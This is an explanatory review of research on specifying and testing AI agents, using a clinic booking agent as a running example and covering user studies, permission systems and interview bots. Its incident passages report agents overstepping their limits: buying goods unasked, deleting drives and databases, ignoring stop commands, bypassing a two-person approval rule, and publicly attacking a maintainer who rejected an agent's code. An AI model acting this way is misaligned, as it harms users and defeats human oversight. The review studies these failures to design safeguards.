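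*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) lists four properties of agents: people delegate decisions to them, they act on other software, they work through many steps, and people have to watch, interrupt and correct them. Each property creates requirements that a chat session would probably not reveal.

Delegating a task to an agent raises the question of when it must ask first. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents, including this one, into types of failure. A chatbot would have responded with text whether he asked it to find eggs or buy them, so it would not have needed a rule about asking before spending money.

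Actions with side effects raise the question of what must be reversible. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a whole section of a user's drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. At the clinic, the agent can restore a cancelled appointment while the slot is still free, but it cannot take back a text message, so the specification should treat cancelling and texting differently.

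An agent that works through many steps can also stop halfway. The clinic needs a rule that the agent keeps the old appointment until it has booked the new one. It needs another rule for when the agent gets stuck, for example that the agent should stop and tell reception what it has and hasn't done.

Oversight only helps if a person can step in fast enough. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, and another agent that kept deleting emails despite repeated commands to stop. A person is unlikely to notice and react within nine seconds, so deletions like the first should require approval beforehand. The second case shows the need for a stop control that works even when the agent ignores messages.

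### Thirty-one beginners try Operator and Manus

Shome and colleagues first collected 102 consumer products marketed as AI agents and sorted their advertised uses into three overlapping groups. Orchestration means operating other software for the user, creation means producing things like slides or apps, and insight means research and recommendations. Because the researchers chose products by how they were marketed, some may not have all four properties of an agent, or any of them.

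They then chose one task from each group: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Most of the 31 participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent. In an hour-long video call, each person attempted two tasks with Operator or Manus, a general-purpose agent that can control a computer. Participants had 20 minutes per task, thought aloud as they worked, and answered interview questions.

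People generally completed the tasks and liked the agents. On the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the average for making slides was 69.8 with Operator and 90.6 with Manus. The averages for the other tasks fell between these. Yet 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Shome and colleagues also identified five barriers to using the agents well, each of which implies a requirement:

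| Barrier | Example | Requirement it implies |
|---|---|---|
| People misjudge what the agent can do and what it needs from them | Operator asked a participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides. The participant thought they had to make the slides themselves. | Explain at the start what the agent can do, and at each handover exactly what the person has to do |
| The agent takes trust for granted | One participant did not want to share a Google account. Another complained that the agent never asked how many beds they wanted. | Explain why access is necessary, offer an alternative, and check preferences before committing to anything |
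| The agent does not adapt to different ways of working | One participant wanted a pause button. Another felt that removing a block of text took longer than making seven other slides. | Let people pause, change one part without redoing the rest, and choose how involved to be |
| Communication takes too much effort | One participant found the agent's output overwhelming, while others wanted regular updates. | Show the main milestones and give details on request |
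| The agent cannot judge its own progress and limits | Operator got stuck on slide-making websites it could not control. Manus recommended courses that did not exist. | Detect repeated failure, stop, say what is unfinished, and admit when information is missing |

Participants asked for the pause button themselves, but an observer has to infer some other requirements from what went wrong. When Operator froze, it gave no error message, and some people blamed their computer's security settings or their own mistakes. One participant hadn't realised Operator was failing. People can't ask for a fix for a failure they don't notice, so somebody who understands the agent should watch the session or read its log afterwards.

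Participants also wrote different kinds of first prompts. Some typed only the first step, expecting to give the next one later, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others wrote a long prompt because they thought they had to get everything right at once. A clinic that watches only one receptionist could easily design the agent around that person's habits.

The researchers checked beforehand that the tasks were simple and doable, so harder tasks would probably reveal more problems. They also didn't compare the agents with a chatbot, and some of the barriers, such as too much text, clearly affect chatbots too. Both agents were 2025 products, and Operator has since become part of ChatGPT. Newer agents probably get stuck less often, but users still have to decide whether to let them use their passwords.

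### When should an agent ask first?

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied a more recent agent, OpenClaw. This open-source program runs on the user's own computer, where it can edit files, run commands and send messages. Twenty computer science students, none of whom had used it before, spent 25 to 30 minutes on five tasks with made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5:

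| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers considered the assignment check the task with the highest stakes, because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file for a grade. But the agent only named the file, which students could check themselves, whereas it sent the email without a preview. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people want to approve actions that are irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't make them want this. They acknowledge that the two tasks differed in other ways. The email was also the least successful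 task, which may explain some of the lower trust.

All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk, although the questionnaire had asked them what was most confusing or risky. One said the agent should have waited for a review, even though that student had told it to send the email. A specification of "write and send the email" would have missed this requirement. An interviewer could probably have discovered it without an agent by asking whether people wanted to see emails before they were sent.

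The agent also saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight students. This would have been harder to predict, because few people would think of a rule about unannounced files until they found such a file.

But asking for permission does not necessarily protect people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

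One group approved or refused every action. Another decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. The 35 people in the third group set rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions that went beyond the request, they approved 133 of 199. This group blocked about 40% of such actions, while the group that decided on every action blocked about 60%.

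Some approvals may have been sensible. Thirty-one people had rules that made the agent ask about phoning the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them said yes. But 17 of 23 also let the agent read private messages. Nothing real was at stake and sessions averaged only 11 minutes, so participants might have been more careful with their own accounts. After the random assignment, Yan recruited extra people for the rules group only, which makes the comparison between groups less reliable.

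*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. They also cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

If the receptionist writes "ask me before cancelling anything", the manager should also test whether she still reads the fortieth approval request carefully. A few firm prohibitions, an undo button and a clear log may protect patients better than more approval requests. Existing products may not offer all of this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

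### Instructions for a colleague and for an AI

People already expect agents to need closer control than a colleague would. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at Google, the researchers' own company, to choose a complex project that would take a few months. The participants had plenty of experience with long-running AI tools. Each spent 20 minutes writing instructions for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing them for an AI, with the order varied between participants. The researchers said the AI was competent and could search the internet, write documents, and write and run code.

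Instructions for a human averaged 175 words, and instructions for an AI averaged 346. Both usually covered the purpose, goals and milestones. When writing for a human, the writers gave a general direction and left the colleague to work out the route, which is the "compass" of the title. They often explained why the project was exciting and asked for the colleague's opinion.

The AI versions were more rigid. All 16 participants specified the output in detail. One wanted a score from 0 to 100 for how novel a research idea was, with reasons. Eight specified where the AI should look for information. For a home renovation project, one listed the city's building and planning departments, the neighbourhood's historical records and social media posts from people with first-hand experience.

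About half also said when the AI had to stop and check in. One told it to wait for approval of the search criteria before starting a literature review, and another wanted a progress document updated every 24 hours. Some versions for a human colleague also mentioned meetings, but participants generally trusted a colleague to know when to ask. One AI version included explicit permission to explore freely, which participants didn't think a human needed.

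Writing instructions for an AI can therefore lead people to state requirements they would leave unsaid with a colleague. But nobody ran the instructions, so we can't tell from the study whether the extra 171 words covered the right problems. Those words reflect what experienced users expected AI to get wrong in 2025. Some of the precautions may no longer be necessary, and Yang and colleagues found that a longer list of requirements could make a model less accurate. The participants said their instructions felt complete, but the practice manager also thought her paragraph was complete before the receptionist tried the agent.

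Petridis and colleagues suggest starting with a small test run of the whole job. An agent that will review hundreds of papers might first review a few, so that the user can see which libraries it cannot access or which steps it skips. They did not test this, but the clinic could easily do something similar by having the agent handle one day of appointments on the copied calendar.

### Four ways to try an agent safely

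Stakeholders can try an agent before it exists if a person secretly plays its part, a method called a Wizard of Oz study. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played a web-browsing agent for 20 people. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) describes the same study and reports that each 90-minute session included six tasks in booking holiday rentals or shopping online. The researchers built in ambiguous requests, mistakes and high-risk actions, and told participants the truth at the end.

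This method lets researchers stage a risky purchase whenever they want to see how people react to one. All of the participants' comments fit the researchers' existing list of 21 design considerations, which included pausing the agent, taking over, correcting its errors and giving permission for high-impact actions. This is only modest evidence that the list is complete, because the researchers also used it to sort the comments.

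A person playing an agent can't show how a real one fails. A researcher playing the clinic's agent would have to think of the mistake of cancelling Tuesday's appointment before checking that Thursday was free, and someone who had thought of that could simply have written a rule against it. The researcher also works at human speed, so participants may feel they have more time to intervene than they would with a real agent.

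A sandbox, which is a closed test environment with fake accounts and copied data, can reveal real failures because the real agent is doing the work. The unannounced schedule file and the clinic's lost appointment both turned up this way. But test emails don't reach real people who might be annoyed by them, such as a professor, and people may take more risks with made-up files than with their own. Fake websites would also hide problems such as the bot detection that blocked Operator on real ones.

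Another safeguard is to have people review the agent's plan before it acts. Microsoft's Magentic-UI lets users edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve irreversible actions. Reviewing the plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the goal or is about to use the wrong website. It is less useful for problems that arise only once work begins.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, which affected the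 price. A plan to "look up the prices" would have seemed fine to users because it would not have shown the estimate or the assumption about residency.

Replaying a recorded run lets several people judge the same behaviour, with no risk of the agent doing further damage. The clinic could show every receptionist a recording of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen again. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) uses an even simpler method, a survey in which people read short stories about possible agent failures and say how they would respond. Stories take little effort to write, but they only cover failures the researchers have already thought of.

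People can also miss errors in a recording. In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people reviewed finished runs with three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the gap is uncertain. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

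A third study, with 12 people, tested an improved display. Participants found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The receptionist may therefore approve a recording because the steps look sensible, so she should also check the resulting calendar.

A recording also can't adapt when somebody changes their mind. In the first study, several participants changed their goal partway through a live task, for example by adding food to an order after seeing the menu. These changes might be useful requirements. The receptionist could watch a recording up to the point where she would have stepped in, then try that step herself in the sandbox.

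### Harms that appear later or affect other people

Even in a realistic sandbox, an hour of testing can't show what happens over several weeks. Wang and colleagues describe a shop run by a Claude agent in which people talked the agent into giving away products and setting prices to zero. The shop went broke over three weeks. Each concession might have seemed harmless alone, and a single tester would have seen only one or two.

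People's behaviour also changes over time. A Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip that ended in a fatal crash. In a first session, people know they are testing something new and that somebody may be watching. The receptionist will probably read every confirmation closely in the first half-hour, which reveals little about how she will read them in March.

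An agent can also have more permissions than its intended task needs. Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A trial with a test account would not have revealed this problem, because the account would have lacked the engineer's permissions.

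The customers who lost that service had never used the agent. In another case, a volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected code from an agent built on OpenClaw because AI had written it. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The person who set up the agent could have spent an hour testing how well it wrote code without learning what it would do to someone who rejected its code.

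Wang and colleagues drew on public incident databases, which probably favour dramatic failures. They warn that their counts don't show how common each type of failure is. All 12 types also occurred when people were closely involved in the work. A short trial would have caught some of these incidents. Someone testing Operator with a shopping request, for example, might well have found the unwanted purchase on the first try. But failures that depend on habit, accumulated history or real permissions are much harder to reproduce in an hour.

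The clinic's sessions could easily miss patients who never write to the agent. If the agent gave all the early slots to people who message at midnight, the receptionist would see successful bookings, while patients who phone when the clinic opens would find none left. The manager could invite some of those patients to discuss the agent before launch. A month after launch, she could compare who got appointments with who got them before, as long as she had kept the old booking records.

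## Could good questions or simulated users do the job instead?

The receptionist mentioned the interpreter rule only after trying the booking agent, but an interviewer might have learned about it in a minute by asking which patients need longer appointments. Asking takes little effort and doesn't require a working agent, so hands-on probing is worth the trouble only if it finds things that good questions would miss.

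Interviews do well in reviews of elicitation techniques. In *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) pooled the existing experiments and found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. The analyst's experience did not seem to matter.

*Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011), a later and fuller review, selected 26 of 564 publications, which reported 30 studies of 43 techniques. Its 17 findings cover interviews, laddering (building a hierarchy of ideas from a person's answers), sorting (having the person put items into groups) and protocol analysis (having the person talk through a task). None of these involves trying a prototype, so the good results for interviews don't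 show whether a prototype would do better.

The evidence is also thin. In *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos could not do a meta-analysis, which combines the numbers from several experiments, because researchers rarely repeated an experiment exactly and often didn't report variances or even averages. Dieste and colleagues instead checked whether similar studies found effects in the same direction. Four of their five new findings rest on the same two studies. One experiment with inexperienced participants tended to find no difference between techniques where other experiments did, so the ranking may not apply to lay users.

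### Interviews with and without paper prototypes

*Requirements Elicitation Methods based on Interviews in Comparison* (Rueda, Panach and Distante, 2020) did include prototypes. Over three years, 30 student teams drew up requirements for software to run a hotel, sell flights or manage a cruise ship. An instructor played the client and gave each team up to four interviews of about half an hour. Ten teams drew paper prototypes and checked them with the client, nine held unstructured interviews, and 11 used Joint Application Design, in which each interviewer has a set role.

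The teams with prototypes listed the most requirements (p = 0.02), but this count included incorrect ones. The result is also shaky, because the typical team listed the most with prototypes, while the upper and lower quartiles were higher for unstructured interviews. The prototype teams listed the fewest non-functional requirements, which cover qualities such as speed or security, although that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Rueda and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 102 teams for adequate statistical power.

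The client in this experiment worked from a fixed list, so a prototype could help a team ask better questions but couldn't help the client discover a new wish.

### A model that asks the questions

A language model can conduct the interview. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared such interviews with having people write their own prompts. Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

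Some participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, which chose each question based on the earlier answers. It asked one group yes-or-no questions and another group open-ended ones. For a third group, it made up examples, such as an unusual email address, and asked whether to accept them. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles instead.

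Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had written or said. Li and colleagues wanted a method that keeps α*C* + β*A* small, where *C* is the effort a person puts in, *A* is how far the model's choices differ from that person's, and α and β weight the two.

To measure the match, the researchers had GPT-4 give a probability *q* that the person would say yes. The score was *q* if the person said yes and 1 − *q* if they said no. Suppose GPT-4 first gives a 60% chance that someone will accept an address ending in .edu, and raises this to 80% after the questions. The score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 if the person accepts the address, and falls from 0.4 to 0.2 if they reject it. The researchers also tracked the average improvement minute by minute, so that faster improvement counted in a method's favor.

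The questions beat people's own prompts in six of ten comparisons on the final score, and in seven of ten when speed counted. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, though the difference on the stolen bread could be due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the prompts people wrote than with no information about those people. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Of the question types, only invented examples clearly improved the predictions. So a concrete case can help people correct a rule they have stated badly, even if the case doesn't come from a working product. An interviewer could ask the receptionist, without building an agent first, how long to book for a patient who brings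 an interpreter.

About the same share of people said yes to each test case after answering GPT-4's questions as after writing a paragraph. This is some evidence that the questions did not push people towards particular answers, although shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. All three tasks also ended in a single yes or no, whereas an agent takes many steps, and a person may have an opinion about any of them.

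### How much interview bots find

*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) used GPT-4o to conduct full requirements interviews. In 33 interviews, students played either the owner of a hair salon or the head of a ski resort chain, after reading a description of the business. The bot had two versions, one with three sentences of instructions and one with detailed interview guidelines.

The short version did better at finding requirements, fully drawing out 61% of those in the descriptions and partly drawing out another 13%. The bots made about as many common interviewing mistakes as students who had received some training. But the interviewees had just read what their business needed, so their answers came from fresh memory and included hardly any tacit knowledge.

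About 15% of the short version's questions introduced a new idea, such as a loyalty programme, compared with 10% for the long version. Korn and colleagues noticed that these suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. When one interviewee wasn't sure how a customer would make a booking, the bot proposed the whole sequence of screens. A requirement elicited this way may be no more reliable than the receptionist's request for parking directions.

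Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *ReqElicitGym*. They removed details from full specifications for 101 websites, leaving about six hidden requirements for each site. For example, a client might ask for a website that searches for stocks and generates reports without saying what the reports should contain. A language model played the client and was supposed to reveal a hidden requirement only when a question touched on it.

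Seven models, mostly from late 2025, conducted the interviews. When the models asked questions without reasoning first, DeepSeek V3.2 did best, finding 32% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 found 13% despite using nearly all of its 20 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 8% and usually stopped after about six turns. Reasoning before each question helped the models ask useful questions sooner, but it did not reliably help them find more requirements.

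The study also separates questions that clarify something the client has mentioned from questions that explore something new. GPT-5.2's clarifying questions uncovered a hidden requirement 4% of the time, and its exploratory ones 22% of the time. The other models showed the same pattern. An agent that checks with the user before starting work, but only clarifies the wording of the request, will probably miss whatever the request leaves out, such as the number of beds the holiday planner never asked about.

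Newer models may interview better, but the method makes a large difference even with the same model. In a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, tested OntoAgent, which prepares for an interview by reading descriptions of other websites and building a checklist from them. Under "search", for instance, the checklist might include filters and sorting. OntoAgent asks about the most relevant items first and drops a topic if the client doesn't need it. The paper compares it with other methods on the same 101 websites:

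| Interview method | All hidden requirements found | Those about visual style |
|---|---|---|
| Model with basic instructions | 13% | under 1% |
| LLMREI, long instructions | 38% | 5% |
| LLMREI, short instructions | 39% | 9% |
| Instructions based on common interviewing mistakes | 52% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 55% |

Adding only the checklist to GPT-5.1 raised its result from 13% to 41%. Most models in the earlier test had hardly asked about appearance, and a checklist is a simple way to keep a model from skipping a whole topic.

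The test favoured this method, though. The checklist and the test cases came from different projects in the same collection of website projects, and the checklist's main headings matched the categories of hidden requirement. A checklist drawn from other clinics might well include interpreters, but it would be much less likely to include an unwritten habit that only one clinic has.

### Helping people write better requirements

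In the study by Mircea and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote people's requirements without interviewing them. It added details, and participants said the rewriting helped them understand their own requirement in 35% of cases. But the ten more experienced participants, who wrote 50 of the 130 requirements, reported six of the seven errors. The other 16 may have received better revisions or may not have noticed the mistakes. If the practice manager uses a model to expand her paragraph, the receptionist should probably check the result.

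People can also learn to write better requirements. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 30 people with little experience of writing prompts to one of two kinds of training. Before and after the training, participants studied example apps, such as a travel adviser or a simple game, and wrote prompts to reproduce them. Their score was the average of the percentage of the app's requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of the app's features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

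One group practised for 40 minutes with an AI tutor that pointed out missing or incorrect requirements. The other watched a 20-minute video about prompting and then practised with ChatGPT. The tutored group's average rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the other group's rose by less than one percentage point. After training, tutored participants left out 3.2 requirements each, down from 5.6, but made slightly more incorrect statements.

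The training closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The test covers only part of elicitation, because participants had to recognise and describe the requirements of somebody else's app rather than work out what they themselves wanted. The tutor also had a list of correct requirements to compare their answers with, which no clinic has for an agent it is still designing.

The other group had a working model to practise on and still did not learn to state requirements, which is a warning for hands-on probing. At the end, everyone could try one of their prompts in ChatGPT and revise it. Of the 15 people in the other group, five changed nothing and eight made only superficial edits, such as rewording. In the tutored group, eight of 15 made meaningful changes to the requirements. A receptionist who tries an agent may likewise need someone to help her turn "that's wrong" into an instruction.

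The tutor also used an element of prototyping. If a participant wrote only that keys should move the pieces in Tetris, it could show a game in which the pieces moved upwards. The benefit therefore came from a mixture of questions, corrections and visible consequences, and the study can't separate their effects.

### A model that plays the stakeholder

A model can also play the person who answers the questions or uses the agent. A clinic could have simulated patients make thousands of bookings overnight. A model can easily send the hundreds of messages it may take to find a rare failure, work that would be tedious for a receptionist.

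Simulated people may not behave like real ones. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as invented people, described by details such as their hobbies and careers. It imitated human participants well on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on the ethics of stealing bread. The researchers concluded that simulated people could not yet replace real participants.

*ReqElicitGym* measures the mismatch more exactly. It took 33 interviews with people, with 555 interviewer turns in total, replaced the people's replies with those of a model acting as the client, and compared whether the person and the model revealed a requirement at each turn. Cohen's kappa was 0.73, which counts as substantial agreement. The model revealed a requirement in 8% of the cases where the person had not, and failed to reveal one in 13% of the cases where the person had.

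Those figures probably overstate the model's ability. The researchers told the model whether each question was relevant and which requirement it concerned, so it had little left to decide. The interviewer's lines were also fixed in advance, so an odd reply could not change the rest of the conversation. The "real users" were probably acting, since the 15 interviews about a salon and 18 about a ski resort exactly match the numbers in Korn and colleagues' study with students.

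Agreement about what to reveal in an interview is also weak evidence about how someone would use an agent. A simulated user would have to lose patience, overlook an error and change its goal partway through, as people did when they saw a menu and added food to an order, but neither of these checks tested whether it would.

However realistic the simulated client in *ReqElicitGym* is, it is allowed to reveal only the requirements on a list its developers wrote. This makes it useful for comparing interview bots, since every bot gets the same client and the researchers know which requirements there are to find. But it also limits the client as a source of requirements, because the client can't reveal a need the developers left off the list.

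### What each method would find at the clinic

The interpreter rule is the easiest of the receptionist's three discoveries to get by asking. An interviewer could ask about exceptions to the ten-minute appointment, and a checklist from other clinics might cover them too. Simulated patients would help only if somebody had already thought to include one with an interpreter, and if whoever judged the result knew that ten minutes was too short.

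The lost appointment is different because it depends on what this agent does. A careful analyst might ask what should happen if the new slot is full, but could not learn from an interview that the agent cancels the old appointment first. Simulated patients could find this quickly if they used the working agent and somebody checked the calendar afterwards. They could also repeat the same request hundreds of times to measure how often the agent fails.

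Any of the methods could produce the request for parking directions. An interview bot might suggest the directions, a model might add them while revising the manager's paragraph, or the agent might happen to mention parking. It would be better to test the request by asking the receptionist for a reason, or asking patients what they found missing from their confirmations, than by repeating the method that produced it.

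A person trying the agent still contributes her reaction to its behaviour, such as whether she thinks a reply would frighten an anxious patient or a confirmation is too long to read at a busy desk. A good interviewer can describe such situations, and even show examples, but has to guess which ones the agent will create.

None of these experiments directly compares trying a working agent with answering good questions. Rueda and colleagues compared interviews with prototypes, but their prototypes were on paper. The studies of interview bots did not give a second group a working agent to try, and in the PolicyPad study both groups had a live model. A fair test would give some receptionists half an hour with the agent and ask others good questions about the same job for half an hour. If the second group also came up with the interpreter rule, trying the agent was not necessary to reveal it.

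## Does trying a model tie people's expectations to what they happened to see?

In half an hour with the booking agent, the receptionist sees perhaps twenty or thirty replies. They show her only its surface behaviour, meaning what it happened to do in those exchanges, and she has to guess what it would do across all the clinic's patients. This can mislead her in two ways.

She may misjudge what the agent can do. After watching it move five appointments correctly, she might assume it can also arrange a course of weekly physiotherapy, which she never asked it to do. She may also ask for less than she otherwise would. For years she has kept a paper list of patients who want to come in sooner if somebody cancels, but she may not think to ask for a waiting list because none of the agent's replies mentioned one.

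The misjudgement is easier to detect, because anyone can ask the agent for weekly physiotherapy and look at the calendar, whereas running the agent will never reveal that she forgot the waiting list. The misjudgement can also cause her to leave out a request. She may see the agent fail once to find neighbouring slots for a mother and two children, decide that it can't do this, and drop a request that the developer could have met by adding a sentence to the instructions.

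### Choosing which questions to send

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, treat misjudgement as a problem for anyone who compares models. An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same questions. In real use, people choose what to send, and they choose partly on the basis of what they have seen the model do. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance on the questions people choose as:

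Σₓ *h*(*x*|*f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *f* is the model, *x* is a question and *f*(*x*) is the model's answer. The term *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *h*(*x*|*f*) is the share of all questions sent to *f* that are *x*. Multiplying the two terms and adding up the results for every possible question (Σₓ) gives the proportion of questions sent that the model answers correctly.

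Their example has 100 questions on each of three subjects: arithmetic, single-variable calculus and the more advanced multivariable calculus. One model can do only arithmetic. Its user notices this and sends it only the arithmetic questions, so *h* is 1/100 for each of those and 0 for the rest. The model gets all of them right, and the total is 100 × 1/100, or 100%.

A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can solve easier single-variable problems too, and sends all 300 questions, so *h* is 1/300 for each question. The model gets 200 right, so the total is 200 × 1/300, or 67%.

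The second model can do everything the first can and more. On a fixed test of all 300 questions, it would score 67% and the first model 33%. Even with a careless user, it gives 200 correct answers to the first model's 100. It could still be the worse choice, depending on how much harm its 100 mistakes do. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful. If a wrong booking harms the clinic more than a right one helps it, the first model is the better choice.

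Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one imperfect model can correctly answer every question that another can. The proof is easy because people could in principle send the stronger model only the questions it gets wrong. Finding out which questions people actually choose to send requires a survey.

### One answer as a clue to another

In a survey by Vafa and colleagues, each person read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logical reasoning.

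For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. That is often sensible, because a correct answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. People were more likely to revise after a wrong answer than after a right one. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey to predict when people would revise. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

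The researchers then compared the expectations BERT predicted with the real answers of eight models. Each model got a score from 0 to 1, which was higher when BERT predicted confidence in answers that were right and doubt about answers that were wrong. The researchers changed how heavily wrong answers counted to represent different users. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for users who rely on a model when they are at least 50% sure of it, but the worst (0.379) for users who need to be 99% sure.

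Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models when wrong answers count much more than right ones. But the margin was small between those models and Alpaca, a much weaker model that had the best score for the cautious user, 0.392. For that user, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. By BERT's estimate, people gave either model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

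The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to anticipate than a weak model's, although making fewer of them is a large advantage. Participants also saw only one answer before they judged, while real users see many.

Some of the mistakes show why people were surprised. Llama 2 correctly answered a question about household saving, so people expected it to get a line of plain arithmetic right, but it didn't. It also correctly followed one footballer through several changes of position, then made a mistake about her teammate in an almost identical puzzle. These models date from 2023, and current ones would have little trouble with either question. How people generalise may have changed less, although Vafa and colleagues expect it to shift as people get to know the models better.

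### Judging a model by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people misjudge models because they assume that whatever is hard for a human is hard for a model. Human difficulty is usually a good guide to what a person can do, since someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites both research teams as evidence that people generalise about models as they would about humans, at least on questions with factual answers.

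Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants expected a connection anyway, and lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

Practice did not correct this. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and after each one they learned whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each colour. The best policy was to give blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI.

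For half the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. In that group, 34% ended up giving it everything, and 55% found the best policy. For the other half, the same AI was an anonymous "black box". In that group, 15% ended up giving it everything, and 73% found the best policy.

Sixty decisions with immediate feedback is more than the receptionist would get in half an hour. But the error had little effect. Over a final round of 20 problems, someone who gave the AI every problem could expect about 13 right answers, compared with about 14 for someone with the best policy. The researchers had also chosen success rates that made this error as likely as possible.

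People can also reject a good system because of one strange failure. Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, gave very useful answers most of the time. Suppose a parent asks it which brand of car seat to buy. A reply about whether to put the seat in the front or the back would be useless, but the mistake would be understandable. A reply about brands of baby food would be just as useless, and baffling. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real failures of one kind or the other, which other parents had rated as equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable failures chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the baffling ones.

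The clinic's lost appointment is a baffling failure of this kind. It needs fixing in any case, and it may also discourage the receptionist from using the agent for jobs it does well.

A newer experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found less sign of this. In it, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. They saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids slightly more than errors on hard ones, but the difference could well be due to chance.

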